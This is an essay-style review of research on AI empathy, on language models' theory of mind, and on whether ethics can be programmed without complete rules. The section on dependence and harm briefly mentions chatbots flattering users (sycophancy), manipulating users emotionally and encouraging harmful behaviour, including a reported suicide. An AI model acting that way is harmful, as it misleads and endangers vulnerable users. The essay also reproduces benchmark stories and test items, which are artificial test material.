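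The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. It was over 0.8 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote them, but about 0.2 against a set of selected replies, some from the crisis-line volunteers. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, and they may have brought different kinds of problems to each source.

*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) describes a systematic review of 15 studies comparing AI with clinicians. The pooled results of 13 favoured AI on perceived empathy. Most of the studies used text, many relied on raters other than patients, and few used validated measures. For short written replies, the results contradict the prediction that machines will do worse. They provide little evidence about how AI compares with a nurse at the bedside or an old friend.

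### Trials of therapy chatbots

People can rate a reply as compassionate without getting any better. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot called Therabot improved symptoms. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot over several years with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list.

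Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group. The effects were large, at about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. Participants also rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists. But a waiting list is an easy comparison, because people on it know they are getting no help, and the trial cannot show whether a human therapist would have done better.

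Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, ran a smaller trial that helps show what produces such improvements. They assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to three weeks of a structured therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention. Compared with no intervention, the therapy chatbot reduced scores on a standard depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44, which was not a significant difference. Neither chatbot significantly affected anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

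An older trial found an effect of similar size with a much simpler program. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) describes the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, in which college students used Woebot for two weeks. Their depression scores fell by about 0.44 standard deviations compared with those of students who received only information. At the time, Woebot followed rules and offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. The trials had different participants and control groups, so the similar results may be a coincidence. But they could also mean that the exercises, or simply setting aside time to think about one's problems, help more than sympathetic language does.

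*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a full year among women during and after pregnancy. This does not refute the shorter trials, because offering someone access to a chatbot is a weaker intervention than asking them to complete three sessions a week. But it does weaken the assumption that the benefits found in those trials last or extend to everyone who is offered a chatbot.

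Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that researchers scored a chatbot's therapy sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but had more trouble adapting its techniques to the individual user. Critics who expected machines to be technically skilled but emotionally cold would probably have predicted different strengths.

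None of these trials shows whether the forecast by Montemayor and colleagues was right, because none compared a chatbot with a person giving the same treatment. The trials also did not measure the outcomes the forecast was about, such as whether patients take their medicine or cope with a cancer diagnosis.

### How an AI label changes the ratings

Researchers can test how much it matters who people think wrote a reply by showing different people the same text with different author labels. The words are identical, so any consistent difference in ratings must come from the label.

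In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked participants to describe a complicated situation they were facing, then gave them a reply written by a person or an AI. The researchers varied the reply's label independently of its source, so some participants saw a false label. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but an AI label made them feel less heard. When the labels were true, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by either source.

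*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, with nine studies and 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Ratings also fell when participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposed human author had used AI.

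| Study | Author of the replies | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | People and AI | Some true, some false | AI text made people feel more heard, but an AI label reduced the effect |
| Rubin and colleagues | AI only | "Human" or "AI" | The same text seemed more empathic with a human label |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | People and AI | True labels or none | AI led in both cases, but true labels cut its lead by more than half |
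| Wenger and colleagues | People and AI | True labels, with a choice of source | People chose humans 57–62% of the time but rated AI replies higher |

These studies support the prediction that people value the same words less when they think a machine wrote them. They do not show that people value replies labelled as AI less than replies from a human stranger. Even when the replies were correctly labelled, participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study rated GPT-4's replies 0.38 points higher than those of the crisis-line volunteers.

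Rubin and colleagues found that the lower ratings came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, the parts of empathy that critics say a machine lacks. A general dislike of AI could also play a role, since Wenger and colleagues point out that people are reluctant to take AI advice on relationships, social issues and moral dilemmas too. But that dislike should affect all kinds of reply about equally, so it doesn't easily explain why the difference was concentrated in these replies.

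The evidence on effort fits Perry's argument less well. In Wenger and colleagues' studies, people felt more cared for when they thought the responder had made more effort, as her argument implies. Yet they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so a machine can give an impression of effort without making any. They may have been judging how much work such a reply would have taken a person.

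In a 2026 paper, Perry proposed that empathy also works as a signal about the future. According to the blog post *why your brain doesnt trust robot hugs* (2026), she explains that people can learn where they stand in someone's social world from that person's empathy, but not from a machine's. If she is right, most of these experiments probably understate what people would lose by replacing human comfort, because they compare AI with strangers on survey websites, who won't be there to help later either. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare AI with someone the recipient already knew.

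### The defence of empathic AI

In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, including the psychologist Paul Bloom, ask whether AI's expressions of empathy leave people feeling understood and cared for, setting aside whether AI is really empathic. If they do, the lack of feeling behind them may matter less than critics think. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that users can feel cared for by a chatbot in much the same way that viewers can become absorbed in a television character they know is fictional.

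They also point out that people get tired of empathising, avoid doing it for strangers, favour their own group and sometimes treat others unfairly to benefit the person they feel for. In the researchers' own informal tests, ChatGPT did none of these things. Those tests are weak evidence about how chatbots behave in general, but the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a tired person or nobody.

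Their evidence on disclosure challenges Montemayor and colleagues more directly. In an experiment they cite, people revealed more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worried less about being judged. A patient who is ashamed of a symptom might therefore tell a machine about it sooner, even if other patients wait for signs that a doctor is listening closely.

The two sides agree that nobody should pass a machine off as a person. Inzlicht and colleagues call hiding the source dishonest and manipulative, but Montemayor and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough. They accept that a chatbot could serve as a "smart journal" that helps people reflect on their feelings, but object to calling this empathy. Health systems are under pressure to pay for fewer hours of human care, and calling a chatbot empathic could lead patients to expect less from staff. Perry and all three philosophers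 later wrote the letter *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (2024) with Shteynberg and colleagues. Wenger and colleagues cite it for the argument that AI's expressions of empathy are deceptive.

Much of this disagreement is about whether "empathy" refers to something in the person who gives comfort or to an effect on the person who receives it. Researchers can test whether the effect occurs and what happens to people who come to rely on it, but they can't determine by experiment how the word should be used.

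### Dependence and harm

Most of the rating studies examined brief exchanges, and the trials that found benefits lasted only weeks. Inzlicht and colleagues list several risks that would take longer to appear. People who get used to tireless sympathy may find their friends disappointing, which could make loneliness worse. People may also get worse at comforting others if they leave it to AI. Companies could use a chatbot's emotional influence to manipulate users. A chatbot that supports everything a user feels may also encourage harmful behaviour. On this last risk, Inzlicht and colleagues cite a news report of a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot.

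Some people do become attached to chatbots. In 2024, Inzlicht and colleagues reported that Replika, a companion chatbot, had two million users, some of whom thought of it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Nautilus' *Your chatbot friend is only pretending to like you* describes how users protested when a change to ChatGPT made it sound robotic to them, and how OpenAI then reversed the change. Such attachment is not necessarily harmful, but it gives companies an incentive to build chatbots that people find hard to leave.

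Nobody knows how common the harms are. A review in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), kept 119 of the 3,137 papers it screened and listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots. The reviewers called the conceptual work on harms speculative. They could not establish how often problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) occur or how much they affect people. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, because of the wide range of high-risk situations it might meet.

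### What survives of the claim

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that different uses of AI need different abilities associated with empathy, and that looking for one true definition of empathy causes confusion. It is sensible to judge the critics' claims the same way, one use at a time. Someone who wants help putting a bad day into words needs a listener that recognises the feeling and responds suitably. Language models can do this in writing, so anyone who thought it required a caring author was wrong.

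Someone who wants to know that they matter to another person needs that other person. Better wording cannot replace that person, and the label experiments suggest that many people notice the absence. This part of the claim still holds for any machine that does not care about the people it talks to. It would not apply to a future machine that did care, but high ratings for a machine's replies would not be evidence that it cared.

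Weizenbaum's objection also remains unrefuted, because it never depended on machines giving bad replies. To test it, researchers would need to find out whether people who receive therapy from machines come to think of themselves and others as objects, but the trials of Therabot and its successors measured symptoms.

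## Whether a program trained on text can track what people believe

People often act on false beliefs, so predicting what someone will do means working out what they believe. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Sceptics often use two arguments to deny that machines have it. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding, and the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Only the second argument implies that a machine will give wrong answers.

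### Searle's Chinese room

Some AI researchers claimed that programs that answered questions about stories literally understood them. Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and argued against it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, although the story does not say so. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that could give the same kind of answer by using stored information about restaurants.

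Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules refer only to the symbols' shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. Searle supposed that the rules became good enough to make his answers "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of a native speaker. He would still not understand a word of the story. A computer running the same program would have nothing he lacked, so he concluded that it would not understand the story either.

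One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is part of a larger system that includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know which symbol referred to hamburgers. A defender can say that the man's head now contains two systems and that the one handling Chinese understands it. Searle objected that the only evidence for this was the quality of the answers, and the dispute was about whether good answers show understanding.

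Searle granted from the start that the machine's answers would match a native speaker's for every story, including stories whose details someone has changed, so no test score can count against his argument. He regarded the brain as a machine and accepted that another machine with the same causal powers could think. He denied only that a program could be sufficient for thought by itself.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

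In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguished form from meaning. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use expressions to get across. To understand an expression is to identify the intent behind it. Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, however much text it is trained on, because its training data contains expressions but no intents.

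They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It does well at small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with a vague compliment like those B used to send. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what sticks or bears are, so it has no useful answer.

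Searle had assumed that a system could manipulate symbols well enough to pass for a speaker. Bender and Koller denied this for systems trained only on form, which they said "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", which they wrote was beyond it and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

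The argument applies especially to theory of mind, because Bender and Koller held that people need something like it to learn language. They cited experiments in which toddlers learned a new word from someone paying attention to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. A program that only reads text never shares attention with anyone in this way. Adults also rely on guesses about a speaker's state of mind to interpret what they hear.

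In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues tested the models of their time and reached a more limited conclusion, about what those models did not yet do. They found that social intelligence and theory of mind "do not emerge automatically" in large language models, although GPT-3 could write stories with convincing emotional arcs. They looked for the cause in how developers trained the models, and suggested changes to the data, the training objective and the design. They also gave a reason to expect that more of the same training would be an inefficient remedy.

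Bender and Koller's prediction is hard to check. They exempted systems that also learn from photographs, or from texts that people have labelled to show how one relates to another. Developers now train assistants on human feedback and often on images, so a defender of the prediction can say it doesn't cover these models' successes. Bender and Koller also discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without matched examples. They wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ones trained on matched examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender could likewise say that any other task a machine learned to do does not require understanding.

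Their claim about arithmetic was more definite, and it has fared badly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites work in which GPT-3 solved mathematics problems like those in school exams by writing out several steps.

### A false-belief story, step by step

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task, which tests whether a child can predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Children usually begin to pass such tasks between four and six. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, gave written versions of these tasks to language models. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reproduced Kosinski's stories and then changed them.

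In one of them, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She cannot see inside it, and she reads the label. A reader can work out what she believes as follows:

1. The bag really contains popcorn.
2. Sam cannot see the popcorn, so the label is her only evidence.
3. The label says "chocolate", and she has no reason to doubt it.
4. Sam therefore believes that the bag contains chocolate.

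GPT-3.5 appeared to track what people believe well. It gave "popcorn" a 100% probability of being the next word when the text described what Sam saw after opening the bag, and "chocolate" a 99% probability when the text described what Sam believed the bag was full of.

A model could get the same answer much more easily by repeating what is written on the label. If it was trained on many stories of this type, it could learn this pattern without tracking what anyone knows. Both methods lead to "chocolate", so the original story cannot show which one the model used.

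Ullman distinguished the steps from the shortcut by making the bag out of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, so step 2 is false, and anyone who follows the steps will conclude that she believes the bag contains popcorn. The shortcut still leads to "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

He made similar changes to a second story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. John then comes back, and the model has to complete a sentence about where he thinks the cat is.

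| Story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag, original | Chocolate | Chocolate (99%) |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing that depends on the label | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
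| Cat, original | Basket | Basket (98%) |
| The containers are transparent | The new container | The old container (94%) |
| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | Box | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | Basket (99%) |

The error in the last row is the hardest to excuse, because Mark put the cat in the box himself. One would expect it from a model that had learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place.

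Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like "5 × 5" correctly but cannot do "213 × 261", it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply. His evidence is limited because he tested one model on a few stories and did not give the altered stories to people. The model's answers were also not entirely consistent. When the story with the transparent bag went on to say that Sam was delighted because she loved eating what she had found, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", at 58%. Ullman had at first reported "chocolate" here as well, and traced the difference to an extra space he had typed before one of the sentences, which would not change the answer of a reader who was tracking Sam's beliefs.

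### The dispute over the early results

Kosinski concluded in early 2023 that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-old children on theory-of-mind tests. He argued that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must reconsider tests they have used on children for decades.

Ullman's main answer was that the models did not really pass. He expected that later ones might, but argued that the dilemma would fail even then, because people judge minds by more than behaviour. It isn't rude to ignore a recorded message that wishes you a nice day, because no one is there. Similarly, a psychologist can trust a test when a child passes it and distrust it when a language model does, since the model was trained on vastly more text than any child has read and probably works differently. Ullman thought that any human mental ability,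 including theory of mind, could in principle be reproduced in silicon. He declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories, because developers could train models on it.

Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models more broadly in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around it. The models showed some ability across six tasks but did poorly on examples designed to defeat shortcuts.

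Kosinski answered some of these criticisms in the version he published in 2024. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, which reduced the risk that models had seen them in training. Each task combined a false-belief story with closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all of them right. A model that always named what the label says, or always chose the wrong place, would therefore fail. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

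James Strachan and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison with people at that time, giving a range of theory-of-mind tests to 1,907 people and to models from the GPT and Llama 2 families. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs, outperformed them on irony, and did worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could often infer that the speaker probably did not know the fact, but did not state this as a firm conclusion. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that many of the test items came from earlier publications, which GPT-4's training text probably included.

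They also describe two studies with less favourable results. In one, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on questions written from scratch. In the other, it passed standard second-order tasks, which ask what one character believes about another character's belief, but did not always pass reworded or altered versions. By 2024, the prediction that models trained on text would fail at false-belief tasks was wrong as a claim about performance. Their competence was still in doubt, because small changes to a story could produce answers that no attentive reader would give.

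### Why the transparent bag was difficult

A model that answers wrongly about the transparent bag may have failed to represent Sam's belief, or it may not have worked out that Sam could see the popcorn. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to tell these explanations apart by making small changes to the story, each of which tested one explanation. They found that models often missed the commonsense fact that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers stated such implications in the story.

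Some failures that looked like an inability to track beliefs therefore came from gaps in knowledge about the physical world. This fits part of what Bender and Koller said, since a program that has never seen anything has to learn about transparency from writing, and writers seldom explain it. But it doesn't fit their stronger claim, because the models could use the missing knowledge once it was given to them in words.

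### How models store characters' beliefs

Interpretability researchers have also looked for characters' beliefs in a model's internal activity as it processes a story. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang trained simple statistical tools that could detect from this activity whether a belief was true or false, both from a character's point of view and from an all-knowing reader's. When the researchers altered the activity along the directions they had found, the model's scores on theory-of-mind questions changed greatly, so the model was probably using this information.

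Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced the process in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They gave an open model, Llama 3 70B, short stories about two characters who each put something in a container, sometimes without seeing what the other did. As the model reads, it gives each character, container and content a kind of tag that records its order in the story, and it stores the matching tags together. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their tags to find the content's tag, then uses that to retrieve the word. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model creates another tag for that relationship, which it uses to look up what the observed character did and add it to the observer's beliefs. The researchers checked this account by copying the model's internal activity from one story into another and seeing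 whether the answer changed as predicted.

Bender and Koller argued that, without meaning, the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. The tagging procedure is a counterexample, at least for simple stories, because it works for any names and objects, and the model learned it without anyone programming it. But the procedure works in very short stories and may fail in longer ones, and researchers have studied only a few models this way.

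None of this would have troubled Searle, because the man in his Chinese room could also follow rules about tags without knowing that the story was about a bottle.

### Broader tests of newer models

False-belief tasks cover only a small part of what people infer about each other. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 types of task from psychology. Some are about sarcasm, hidden emotions or conflicting desires, and others are about what a person can see from a particular position. The researchers tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. They asked every question five times, rearranging the options to keep their order from affecting the results.

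Early models such as Llama 2 scored between 45% and 55%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. Most scores for emotion, desire and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. On average, scores were about 15 points lower on questions about second-order false beliefs than on questions about first-order ones.

The models' median score was about 20%, which is below chance, on questions about perception, such as how a group of objects looks to someone standing elsewhere. Even GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a task about how seeing something leads to knowing it, which children master early, but it scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which they master later. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language rather than building it on perception as children do. Pi and colleagues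 found a similar gap between seeing and knowing with the transparent bag.

But the method may exaggerate the weakness. The researchers told the models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and many people would also struggle to imagine a scene from another angle if they had to answer at once. The study also has no real human baseline. It reports how often two trained annotators agreed when checking the questions, which shows that a question is clear but doesn't measure how well ordinary people would do on it. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote many of the questions, although people checked them.

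Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, tested newer models and asked them to answer in their own words. The stories follow a test designed for children and are told over several turns, with questions along the way. In one story, Leo asks his mother for a toy car. He then shouts that he wants a robot instead, but she does not hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag because he thinks his mother heard him, so he took her to mean that the robots were sold out.

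A story counted as correct only if every answer was right. On stories that needed no pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% right and GPT-5.4 got 87%, compared with 76% for people. Two smaller or older models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, were close to the human score, and two Llama models were well below it. On the hardest stories, those like Leo's, people got 25% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 57%, but its score fell to 29% when the researchers added illustrations it didn't need. The human figures are rough. In several categories they are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that they come from few attempts.

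### Using beliefs in order to act

In all of these tests, someone else decides that a character's belief matters and asks about it, but in ordinary life people have to notice for themselves that another person's knowledge matters and then act on it. A model could have what researchers sometimes call "literal" theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about mental states, without having "functional" theory of mind, the ability to use the answers in its own decisions.

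*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested the second with a coordination game. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. If one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, the words might be "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows about the other, and the instructions tell both players who knows what.

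| What the players know | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "Stitches", which suits both | Nearly 100% | Under 50% |
| The tailor knows the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | "Scalpel", the only sensible choice for the surgeon | Nearly 100% | About 20–30% |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "Bicycle", which favours neither profession | Struggled unless told to consider what the other player knew | 10–30% with that instruction, almost none without it |

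In the second condition, the tailor's usual mistake was to choose a word about tailoring and overlook the surgeon's ignorance. In the third, at least one player usually chose a word from its own profession. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly in their written reasoning but still chose a word that did not match, so they had the literal ability without the functional one.

The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, eight of Google's open Gemma models, and four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from other developers. They conclude that only frontier models manage the task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only frontier model they tested. It had also written the word lists, which may have helped it guess which words went together. No people played, which matters most for the third condition,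 because a human tailor and a human surgeon might not both settle on "bicycle".

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, did include people. They reversed the false-belief task by having the model create the belief. For example, to make Liam believe that an object is in one room when it is really in another, the model could let him see it in the first room, send him out and then move it. The model could only move characters and objects or change an object's state, and could not tell anyone anything. Harder goals combined up to three such beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs.

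Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to outperform the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them on the false-belief tasks, and the other four models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, did worse. The comparison is imperfect because the people used a visual interface and first had to pass two easy tasks, while the models worked in text. Every model's performance varied more than people's when the same problem moved from, say, a hospital to a wedding reception, which is some evidence against the models' competence.

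The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times higher when it only had to answer questions than when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so the gap is not a fixed limit on programs that learn from text.

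## Whether ethics can be programmed without a complete set of rules

Someone who can work out what other people believe may still not know how to treat them. Programming a computer to tell right from wrong seems to require writing down what right and wrong are, and many philosophers have doubted that anyone could do this. The doubt leads to an impossibility argument:

1. Nobody can write a set of rules that gives the right moral verdict in every situation.
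2. A computer can only follow rules that somebody has written.
3. Therefore no computer can judge right and wrong as people do.

If the argument is sound, a program should do badly on moral cases that its programmers did not foresee.

### Turing's traffic lights

Turing discussed a similar argument in 1950, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. His example was a driver whose rule is to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one. If a fault makes both lights come on together, the rule requires the driver both to stop and to go. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

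Turing was answering critics who reasoned that anyone who lived by a definite set of rules would be a mere machine, and that people are not machines because nobody has such a set. He pointed out that the conclusion does not follow. Even if everything that lives by a complete set of rules is a machine, there may be other machines that don't, just as an animal that isn't a poodle may still be a dog.

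Turing suspected that people were confusing two kinds of rule. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can consciously follow, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature about what a body does, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument is valid if it is about laws of behaviour, because every machine obeys such laws. But someone then has to show that no complete set of laws describes human behaviour, and failing to find the laws does not show that they don't exist. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. The program obeyed exact laws, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

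### Dreyfus and the regress of rules

Hubert Dreyfus thought Turing had missed a deeper difficulty. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people's skills may be impossible to state formally. If so, no rules could describe what people do, let alone what they should do.

His main argument came from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. To apply a rule, one has to recognise the situation it is meant for. If that takes a second rule, applying the second rule takes a third, and so on without end. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) gives the example of a rule for recognising plants that mentions leaves, bark and the colour green, and so needs further rules for recognising each of those.

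Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they are in a situation and have a purpose there, which at some point makes the meaning of a rule obvious. A computer is not in a situation, so its programmers have to end the regress by giving it data that mean the same thing in every context, such as holes in a punched card. Everything after that must follow from rules.

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for a very great intelligence. Dreyfus doubted that the human world divides into such elements, and replied that human knowledge might not consist of them at all. To recognise a chair, for example, one has to understand how it relates to other objects and to people, who have a certain shape and get tired. A mistake or an embarrassing situation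 is even harder to define by a list of facts.

He was writing about language and problem solving, but his argument also applies to ethics. A program cannot follow a rule against cruelty unless it can recognise cruelty, and the same laugh can be kind or cruel depending on who is laughing, at whom, and who else is listening.

A review in The New York Review of Books took Dreyfus to mean that a computer could not conceivably imitate certain features of human thought. One of these was tolerance of ambiguity, such as ignoring a meaning of a word that would matter in another context. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier work in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing him of concluding that no algorithm could do a task because he could not imagine one that did. Papert's tone was hostile, but he had identified a real gap in the argument,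 since showing that one method fails does not rule out methods nobody has thought of.

### How Dreyfus's criticism fared

The programs of the time did have the weakness Dreyfus described. SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, could obey English commands about a simplified world of blocks. Researchers hoped to make such small worlds more realistic and combine them until they approached the real one. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart reported that this had failed, and that SHRDLU's author, Terry Winograd, had lost faith in AI. In their view, the difficulty of representing common sense had stopped all theoretical progress in the field for ten years.

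In their 2014 study, Armstrong and his co-authors thought that Dreyfus's 1965 predictions had often been right for the right reasons. He had expected the optimism of the time to fade and had recognised the importance of context. But he also wrote that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that researchers would eventually have to think about non-digital machines. By 2014, digital computers could beat every human at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. Dreyfus had not foreseen that AI researchers would develop new methods for the problems he described. He later said that he had never called such achievements impossible, but Armstrong and his co-authors judged him by what he wrote in 1965.

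### What changes when a machine learns from examples

The argument wrongly assumes that a computer can only follow rules somebody has written, which confuses the two kinds of rule that Turing distinguished. A computer follows its program exactly, but the program need not contain rules of conduct. The program that runs a language model consists mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. During training, the computer adjusts many of those numbers so that the model predicts text better. The adjusted numbers store what the model learns about promises or cruelty, which nobody wrote down as rules.

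A language model can answer a question about what to do when a traffic light shows red and green together, even if no programmer foresaw the question. Its training text contains many descriptions of broken equipment, cautious drivers and accidents, and it can draw on all of them. Its answer may still be bad, but it won't fail just because a rule is missing.

Turing asked how learning could change a machine's rules of operation if those rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which hold temporarily. He compared this with the United States Constitution, presumably because legislators can change ordinary laws while the framework for making them stays in place.

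By 1988 the Dreyfus brothers accepted much of this themselves. They wrote that neural networks, which learn from examples, did not depend on the assumption that every area of life has an underlying theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years may learn how they behave from typical cases, without any theory of physics. The brothers thought the same might be true of the social world.

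The brothers still doubted whether a network could handle new cases. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and people agree on how to continue a sequence only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. The brothers suggested that a network might have to have human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could be injured, before it could learn from its own experience to generalise as people do. Otherwise, its trainers would have to specify which generalisations were acceptable.

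Language models learn in a way the brothers did not consider. They have no human body, and their trainers do not specify every generalisation, but they learn from text written by people with bodies and needs. GPT-4.5's success at estimating how appropriate people find everyday behaviour shows that this kind of performance does not require a human body, although having one may matter for judgements that people seldom put into words.

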